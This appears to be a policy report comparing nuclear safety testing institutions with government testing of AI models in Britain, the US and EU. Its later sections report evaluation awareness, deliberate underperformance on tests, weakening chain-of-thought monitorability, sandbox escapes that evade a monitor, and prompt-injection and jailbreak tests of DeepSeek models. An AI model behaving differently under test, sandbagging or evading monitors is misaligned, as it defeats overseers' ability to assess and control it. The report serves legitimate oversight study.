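In June 2018 the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) decided to close its Halden reactor. World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned* reports that IFE had lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in seven years and needed extra money from the Norwegian government. Norway paid about 30% of the cost of the joint programme and the other members paid the rest, according to World Nuclear News' *Opportunities from Halden closure discussed*. But IFE, an independent foundation, carried the financial risk of running the reactor,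 so sharing the cost of experiments did not keep it open.

The NEA (2024) reported that its members had since also lost access to two Russian facilities, the MIR test reactor and the PSB-VVER cooling model. It expected PKL to close in 2024 and LSTF soon after.

Some of Halden's work went on after the reactor shut down. IFE compiled its fuel and materials data into a database and released it to project members and the NEA in 2024. Staff at Studsvik in Sweden are examining the remaining samples and should finish at the end of 2026, according to the NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*. Research on control rooms and human error continues as a separate project, Halden HTO.

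### FIDES, many reactors instead of one

The NEA has responded to the loss of Halden mainly through the Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES), which began in 2021 and is now in its second version, FIDES-II. Members pay into a common fund, and a governing board divides the money among experiments at different reactors, so work can continue if one closes. The reactors include BR2 in Belgium, LVR-15 in the Czech Republic and several in the United States.

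Spreading the work across facilities means shipping radioactive samples between them, and a container that one facility can accept may not be licensed at another. The US Department of Energy lists this among the problems discussed at a workshop after Halden closed. Each reactor also needs its own instruments. One FIDES-II project, INCREASE, is developing a capsule that measures how steel loses its tension while neutrons bombard it. The NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* says the capsule will only partly replace what Halden could do.

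FIDES-II is behind its original schedule. Its P2M experiment, which will melt the centre of a fuel rod, was due to start tests in Belgium by summer 2023, but the second melting test has slipped to the term that begins in April 2027. In HERA, the Idaho laboratory subjects heavily used fuel to power surges. It ran the first such test on 14 May 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Joint NEA project performs high-burnup test*, eight months later than planned.

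By April 2026, FIDES-II had nine experiments under way, and members had seen results from a second test in Idaho of heavily used fuel. The governing board settled the programme for the next term at its meeting that month, according to the NEA (2026).

### Projects running in 2026

The table lists the main experimental projects whose stated terms include 2026.

| Project | Subject | Current term |
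|---|---|---|
| CABRI | Fuel in sudden power surges | 2000–2026 |
| Halden fuel and materials | Samples left from the reactor | 2023–2026 |
| RBHT-II | Heat transfer in bundles of rods | 2023–2026 |
| FAIR | Fire risk | 2023–2026 |
| Halden HTO | Human performance and organisation | 2024–2026 |
| LOFC | Loss of coolant flow in a gas-cooled reactor | 2011–2027 |
| FIDES-II | Fuel and materials in several reactors | 2024–2027 |
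| ATLAS-4 | Cooling system and containment | 2025–2028 |
| POLCA | Loss of cooling in a spent fuel pool | 2024–2028 |
| SCIP-5 | Damage to fuel tubes | 2024–2029 |
| COPS | Properties of molten core material | 2024–2029 |

Several other projects, including one at PANDA, a Swiss containment test facility, were due to end in 2025 but may have continued. Members also pool records from operating plants in databases such as ICDE, which covers common-cause failures.

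### Who pays, and who chooses the tests

Regulators, expert bodies and the companies they assess often sit on the same boards. For the third phase of ATLAS, Kang lists the regulators of the United States, Spain and the United Arab Emirates as expected partners, along with Bel V, GRS, EDF and the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

FIDES-II publishes each member's contribution. The table groups them for 2021 to 2027.

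| Members | Million euros | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry research bodies | 9.3 | 34% |
| Regulators and TSOs | 9.2 | 34% |
| Other research institutes and public bodies | 8.6 | 32% |

The second row includes a Swiss research institute that pays jointly with the country's regulator. The largest single contributors are the NRC, with €3.8 million, and EDF, with €2.9 million.

The board tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, most decisions need the support of members who provide at least two-thirds of the money. The nine industry members together would have barely enough votes to block a decision, but not enough to pass one. Industry has more influence over which proposals reach the board. Members who propose an experiment must help to pay for it, with money or in kind, and they jointly own the results. Other members may use the results only for internal research and development.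 Outsiders must wait until October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect, unless the board sets a different period.

The NEA wants more industry money because public bodies fund most of its safety projects and some cannot afford to join more. It acknowledges that industry funding requires attention to conflicts of interest and to how much data companies will disclose. The interests of companies and regulators overlap but can differ. Jean Smith of EPRI, the American industry's research body, said the projects help to "accelerate deployment of technology". A regulator may prefer an experiment that could slow deployment, and it needs money and allies to get that experiment onto the programme.

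### Common data, separate analysis

A regulator can more easily stay independent of a vendor when they share measurements than when they share calculations. A pressure reading should be the same whoever paid for the test, and each side can use it to check its own codes, including for errors that both inherited from an older code. If their codes then disagree, they can debate the models without disputing the data. Sharing test facilities also saves more money than sharing analysis, because a second test reactor costs far more than a second team of analysts.

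But when countries rely on the same tests, any condition those tests leave out is a gap in what they all know. Most earlier power-surge tests on heavily used fuel, at CABRI and a Japanese reactor, used badly corroded tubes and pulses of 5 to 30 milliseconds. A surge in a power reactor would more likely last 30 to 80 milliseconds. The heavy corrosion and shorter pulses both make fuel more likely to fail in the test than in a plant, so the results erred on the side of caution. This bias still affected every country that relied on the tests, and HERA will measure how much the pulse length matters.

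The data can also be false. In 2019 IFE began investigating past work at Halden and found misconduct in five projects for four customers between 1995 and 2003. According to the Norwegian regulator, DSA, staff had manipulated results or changed test set-ups without telling the customers. The environmental group Bellona (2020) reports that researchers fabricated tests when they could not meet requirements or deadlines.

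Emails released by the NRC show that an American customer's fuel tests from the 1990s were among those affected, and that DSA relied on customers to determine how they had used the results. DSA and IFE both took the matter to prosecutors, who, according to IFE, found no reasonable basis for an investigation.

The misconduct did not affect the joint NEA programme, according to DSA (2020). Many organisations compared the joint results with their own calculations, which may have made cheating there riskier, though five cases are too few to show this. Separate analysis may miss readings that a laboratory altered before sharing them, because every team starts from the same false numbers. FIDES-II members accept results without any warranty that they are accurate or complete.

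Access to raw readings makes such problems easier to find, and the NEA wants projects to preserve them along with the processed data. Repeating a test elsewhere is a stronger check. FIDES-II plans to do this for some steel samples in INCREASE, by testing matching samples at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's reactor and at Petten in the Netherlands. A regulator with its own facility, such as ASNR with PASTIS, can also repeat some measurements. The closures of large models of whole cooling systems leave fewer places to repeat tests on those systems.

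## How do governments obtain the expertise to test AI systems?

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests advanced AI models. All three employ their own specialists and also use outside experts. They differ more in what they can demand from developers. AI developers in Britain and the United States, unlike reactor operators, need no licence to release a model, so official testers there normally see a model beforehand only if the developer lets them.

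| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the science department, with no law of its own | Part of the Commerce Department | EU AI Act of 2024 |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with five companies | No general right to test first |
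| Publication | Publishes some results | Had stopped by August 2026 | Must protect trade secrets |
| Can it demand a model? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it block one? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

### Britain's institute and its borrowed access

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and that it attracts good engineers although it pays less than private companies.

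AISI also wrote Inspect, a free program for running tests. The tester supplies a set of tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect gives each task to the model, lets it use tools inside a sealed-off computer, and records what it does. The tester can repeat the same tasks with another model. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, which makes their results easier to compare. But a fault in the program could affect all their results, much as an error in one reactor code can carry over into the codes developed from it.

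The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot make a company hand over a model without new legislation. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that it had declined to submit a model to AISI.

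The administration soon reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted only 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but AISI had no way to delay a release until it could catch up. By December AISI had published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

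Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute keeps Britain informed about what American and Chinese developers are building, and it relies partly on their goodwill to do so. A law could secure access to models that companies sell in Britain, but it would be harder to enforce for a model that exists only on American servers and that the US government wants to keep there.

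The institute can still give the government unwelcome advice. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister's office published a letter to Andy Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the letter said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The government chose to publish this letter, but because the institute is part of a ministry, it has less protection than a separate institute would if ministers preferred to keep such advice private.

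### The American centre

The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

The centre signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements let it test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

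Few outsiders can judge that work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre published some reports, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls the centre "tiny" and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre had no permanent leader. The head of NIST now also runs the centre.

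Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

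Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. Both could happen. A test result is more useful if it reaches decision-makers, but they shouldn't be able to edit it. If the centre still published its reports, outsiders could at least compare its findings with what the White House did.

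NIST is also building other testing capacity. In July 2026 it announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Using unpublished data prevents developers from training their models on the test questions.

### Classified tests and the power to block

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, a leading part in testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a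 model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also limits NIST, which houses the centre with the testing agreements, to a consulting role. The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not meet it on that ground alone.

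The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it did not release the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense because they could help both attackers and developers who want a flattering score, but it is harder to see why the procedure has to be secret.

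The administration has also restricted access to models, although no licensing law exists. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). CAISI cannot stop a release, but the administration evidently can, and companies know this when they decide whether to volunteer for a test.

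The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres' agreements with the government restrict their other work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, although the centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and defence contracts.

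### What the nuclear laboratories test

Scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories have knowledge of nuclear weapons that no AI company may lawfully hold. A company can ask its model how to enrich uranium, but it may not be able to tell whether the answer would help a weapons programme or is a harmless mistake. A weapons scientist can tell, but may be unable to explain why in public.

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), set up a task force to bring expertise from across the government into AI testing. Its members included the Department of Energy, ten of the department's national laboratories and the NSA, and it covered risks including nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats.

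Anthropic (2025) describes a related project in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The department's nuclear weapons agency had been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. It gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about topics such as nuclear medicine or power stations. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. In preliminary tests on artificial examples, the classifier was right 96% of the time. However, if only one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, false alarms would far outnumber real detections even at a low false alarm rate.

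The laboratories have a conflict of interest similar to the one in reactor licensing. The Department of Energy promotes the use of AI in science through its Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and whose partners include leading AI companies. A laboratory may therefore test a company's model for the government while relying on that company for help with research. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum also gave the energy secretary the task of working with the industry to protect data centres and advanced AI from attack.

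### One test from request to publication

In July 2025 the White House directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and published both its methods and its results. The centre did not need DeepSeek's permission because the company had released its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. CAISI could download them and run the models on its own servers.

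CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. Some sets were public, and the centre had built others with universities and federal agencies. To test security, it gave the models simulated office tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. An agent that followed these instructions might send fraudulent emails or give away a user's password.

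The centre published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* on 30 September 2025, about ten weeks after the request. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents based on American models. When the centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

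The government that requested the test wanted American AI to win, and the commerce secretary promptly cited the result as proof that it had. The measurements could still be right, and because the model's weights are public, other researchers can repeat much of the work, except the parts that used private tasks. Outsiders can't check a test of an unreleased American model this way.

AISI has also tested open-weight models to measure how far they trail the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent Chinese models, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

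### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on matters other than testing, such as helping European companies adopt AI. The office also hires outsiders for testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for help with risks that include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model.

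The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers than the British or American bodies. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks, if the developer's documents do not settle whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can ask for access through the developer's normal interface or by other means, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

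The Act lets developers release models without the Office's approval. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate their own models and report serious incidents. The Office may therefore first examine a model when millions of people already use it. It has the right to demand source code, but it can do little with that right unless it has people who can understand the code.

### The international network

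Ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

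Members compare methods and run tests together. A 2025 exercise checked whether safeguards that work in English also work in ten languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili. A small institute can contribute a great deal to such a test, because native speakers notice evasions that would not show up in a translated score.

The network gives its members no legal right to a developer's model. The American request of September 2026 showed that membership does not guarantee access, since Britain and the United States both belong to the network. Members can always test open models together.

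### Who pays the outside evaluators?

Private and non-profit groups do some of the best-known testing, and their source of funding matters, as it does for a reactor regulator's contractors. METR, a California non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, is funded mainly by donations. It says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing power. Other groups, such as Apollo Research in London, have worked for developers under contract.

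Evaluators funded by donations still depend on developers for access. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't know what the report would have contained without the approval requirement. Oak Ridge had better terms in its 2019 agreement with the NRC, which let the laboratory publish disputed work under its own name.

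Governments buy expertise from some companies that also work with AI developers. The Guardian (2025) reported that AISI had hired Faculty, a British consultancy, to study how criminals might use language models. Faculty also resold OpenAI's models and advised clients on using them. Such a company may know the models very well, but it could lose sales if its findings discourage clients from using them.

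The clearest conflict-of-interest rules are in the EU's AI Act. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must be independent of every AI developer. So must members of the Act's scientific panel, who must also publish declarations of their interests. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice must also use independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

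The second exception reflects a real shortage. The British government hopes to increase the supply and has announced an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify firms that meet them, which would help buyers identify competent ones. But AISI would also be helping to promote an industry whose work it may have to criticise, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit.

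### What the law is adding

Illinois has passed the first American state law that requires outside audits of the largest AI developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An audit differs from a test of a model. An auditor may check whether a company did what its safety policy promised, and a company can do that even if the policy promises little.

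Three federal proposals would go further, but Congress has passed none of them. The table shows their status on 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

| Measure | Status | Main effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Proposal | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
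| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposal | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act is the closest to reactor licensing, because the developer would have to wait for an answer. Evaluators would no longer depend on developers' goodwill, but they would be under pressure to meet the deadline.

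The SAFE AI Act draft would give evaluators access by basing them in AI companies, where they could watch a model during training and talk to the engineers, instead of receiving a finished product a few weeks before release. They might also come to see the company's problems from its own point of view. The draft would make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

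Any of these plans would need far more people than the United States now pays for. If one evaluator costs $300,000 a year, including computing and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would cover about 33 people. That would be six or seven for each of the five companies with testing agreements, with nobody left to develop new tests or examine foreign models.

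## What would each nuclear arrangement look like for AI testing?

Comparisons of AI with nuclear technology often focus on weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. Most concern the invention of the bomb, strategy between rival powers, or international bodies and treaties. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), for example, starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on the spread of atomic weapons. A smaller, newer group of works deals with safety regulation within one country, for which the closest model is the regulator of nuclear power plants.

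### Proposals that borrow from nuclear regulation

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) cites the NRC as a precedent for a new American agency. Sunstein prefers five members to a single head and in principle wants them to be independent of the president. But recent Supreme Court decisions probably rule out that independence, so Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, although no court could enforce the promise.

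*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the DOE does with nuclear facilities. The DOE's laboratories, NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, an arrangement based partly on nuclear plant oversight. The NRC stations resident inspectors at power plants, but according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, physical presence matters less than broad rights to information and long familiarity with one company.

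*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed proposal on who should test AI. It compares nine auditing regimes, including aircraft certification and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the work where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, and the information was sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could check a company's management and security under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. The paper did not measure how well the nine regimes worked, so the comparison shows how governments have divided the work but not whether those arrangements succeed.

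*From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats American nuclear regulation as an example of detailed rules, which AI regulators do not yet know enough to write. It recommends that developers work out adequate safety practices under close oversight while regulators learn from them and build their own expertise.

### Why some authors reject the comparison

Hatz cites critics including Kaushik, Stewart, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero. They point out that a nuclear weapon has one use while AI has thousands, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead the field. Experts also disagree about the risks, and nobody can predict how the technology will develop.

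Much of this criticism is aimed at proposals for an "IAEA for AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers that a finished model may be intangible, but training one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. It concedes that scientists have not agreed on the risks of future models. Hatz adds that comparing the two fields can be useful even where they differ, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

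The difficulty of detecting software matters little when a known company hands a known model to a government, but the disagreement about risks matters much more because testers have to decide what counts as dangerous. *When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) raises the objection most relevant to testing: engineers specify a reactor, but a model's behaviour emerges from training, so nobody can directly analyse it or audit it against a regulation. The paper still supports an expert agency, with licensing, compulsory disclosure of training data and the power to intervene quickly. It also calls for research on AI designs whose safety can be proved.

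### One model, 30 days

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and a law gives the government 30 days to judge whether the model provides dangerous help with a biological weapon. The law also lets the government block the release, a power that neither Britain nor the United States has put into statute.

The testers get a version of the model without its usual refusals, since these can hide what the model can do. They recruit 60 biology graduates to plan a harmless laboratory task that takes similar skills. Half use the model and half use only a search engine. Twelve of the 30 with the model have succeeded by day 24, compared with six of the 30 without it.

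The success rate has doubled, from 20% to 40%, but the groups are small. The standard error of the 20-point difference is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.115

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −3 to +43 points, so the model could help a lot or not at all. With 100 people in each group, the same success rates would give an interval of 8 to 32 points, but the testers cannot recruit and vet 200 people in time. Specialists also read the model's answers. Most think the help is dangerous, but one disagrees.

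The evidence is the same in each version of the case below.

### With in-house testers

In an in-house arrangement, the testers would work for the regulator, as ONR's inspectors do. They would already have security clearance, so they could start on the first day. They could also borrow biologists from other parts of government. Britain's AISI has links of this kind, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* mentions close work with defence science agencies.

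An ethics officer checks each tester's shares and former employers. This may reveal that a biologist used to work for the developer, but the officer can do little about the organisation's own conflicts of interest, such as AISI's place in a ministry that promotes the AI industry.

On day 24 the head of testing signs the finding, and the head of the regulator has until day 30 to decide. A head of the regulator who wants to approve the release may ask whether "no statistically clear effect" would be a fair summary. That wording would be accurate but would hide the specialists' warning. The testers are better protected if they sign and date their assessment before senior managers see it, and if the file records the one dissent.

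The regulator also controls publication. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Taxpayers could fund the work, or developers could pay fees, as nuclear operators do in Britain. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix.

### With a separate public institute

In this arrangement, the testers belong to an institute like France's former IRSN. The law should give the institute its own right to access the model, because otherwise it must wait for the regulator to pass on access. The regulator sends its question on day 1, and the institute's ethics committee checks the testing team for conflicts of interest.

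On day 24 the institute's director signs an expert opinion that the model probably gives dangerous help. The regulator then has six days to decide whether to follow the opinion. The regulator needs staff who understand why an interval of −3 to +43 points does not show that the model is harmless.

If the institute's opinion were public, a regulator that rejected it would have to explain why. But IRSN did not publish its opinions on national defence, and a biological weapons test would probably fall under a similar exception. Without that publicity, the institute would lose its best protection. It could publish its conclusion and its level of confidence, and send the tasks and the model's answers only to a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

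The institute would be funded mainly with public money. A budget fixed for several years would make it harder for a minister to punish it for an unwelcome opinion.

### With a contracted laboratory

The AI regulator has few biologists of its own, so it hires a national laboratory, as the NRC hires Oak Ridge. The contract has to be in place before the model arrives, so the regulator needs a standing framework contract like ONR's. The framework must also require the laboratory to protect the developer's secrets.

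The laboratory discloses that a different team there uses the developer's models for research. The regulator has no time to look for another laboratory, so it can either insist on staff who have no part in that project or waive the conflict. It also depends on the laboratory to disclose its other work honestly, as the NRC depended on SAIC.

On day 24 the project leader signs a technical report. An official then summarises it in a finding, signs the finding and passes it to the head of the regulator. This extra step gives the regulator a chance to catch mistakes, but the summary may leave out the specialists' warning or the uncertainty in the figures.

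The contract determines what the public sees. It could let the laboratory publish disputed work, as Oak Ridge's did. The terms can be worse if the developer arranges the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three reviewers, who work for METR, did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

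The regulator pays the laboratory and could recover the cost from the developer, as German authorities do with their experts' fees.

| | In-house testers | Separate public institute | Contracted laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | The regulator's staff | The institute, if the law names it | The laboratory, under its contract |
| Who checks conflicts? | The regulator's ethics officer | The institute's ethics committee | The regulator, from the laboratory's disclosures |
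| Who signs the finding? | Head of testing | The institute's director | Project leader signs the report, an official signs the finding |
| Who decides? | Head of the regulator | Head of the regulator | Head of the regulator |
| Who publishes? | The regulator | The institute, except for secret parts | The regulator, or the laboratory if the contract allows |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers or developers' fees | Mainly taxpayers | The regulator, which may bill the developer |
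| Main weakness in this case | Managers can soften the finding | Secrecy may prevent publication | No time to replace a laboratory with a conflict |

### Where reactors and AI models differ

An engineer who knows a reactor's power can estimate its decay heat an hour after shutdown, whoever built it, but no formula converts an AI test result of 12 successes out of 30 into the probability of an attack. A probabilistic risk assessment would not help, because nobody has a long record of terrorists using language models.

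AI models also change much faster than reactor designs. The NRC took 14 months to review the Clinch River application, and the design will stay largely the same for decades. AISI evaluated more than 30 models in about two years, or more than one a month. A team that spent 14 months on one model would probably finish after the developer had replaced it.

Governments can own much of what they need to test reactor safety, as France does with PASTIS. They can also run open-weight models on their own computers, but the most capable models usually run only on their developers' servers. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's refusal to submit Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing caused concern in AISI and elsewhere in the British government.

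AI testers have a large advantage over reactor experts because they can run the actual product thousands of times. Reactor experts mostly work with scale models and computer codes, since they cannot routinely melt full-size cores. But AI testers have to keep many of their tasks secret, because publishing a task can make later results invalid. Measurements of steam condensing on a wall stay valid after publication, so countries can share nuclear data more freely than AI tests.

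### When a model recognises the test

A steel sample breaks the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presents the UK institute's latest evidence. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

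The 96% figure does not show how often Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

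A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the task was obviously artificial.

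In the invented case, suppose the model recognises that it is being tested and gives worse help than it could. Seven graduates succeed with the model, instead of the 12 who would have succeeded with its full help, and six succeed without it. In-house testers, a separate institute and a contracted laboratory would all wrongly report almost no effect. This error could occur even if everyone involved was honest, unlike at Halden, where people falsified results.

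Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but that check is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some of them faster than expected. For example, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

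AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do. The monitor could see only the model's actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

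Developers and governments are both working on the problem of models that recognise tests or deliberately underperform on them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both behaviours in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions to give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Testers could also examine the model's internal workings, but they would need far more access than a normal user has.

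### Which nuclear lessons carry over

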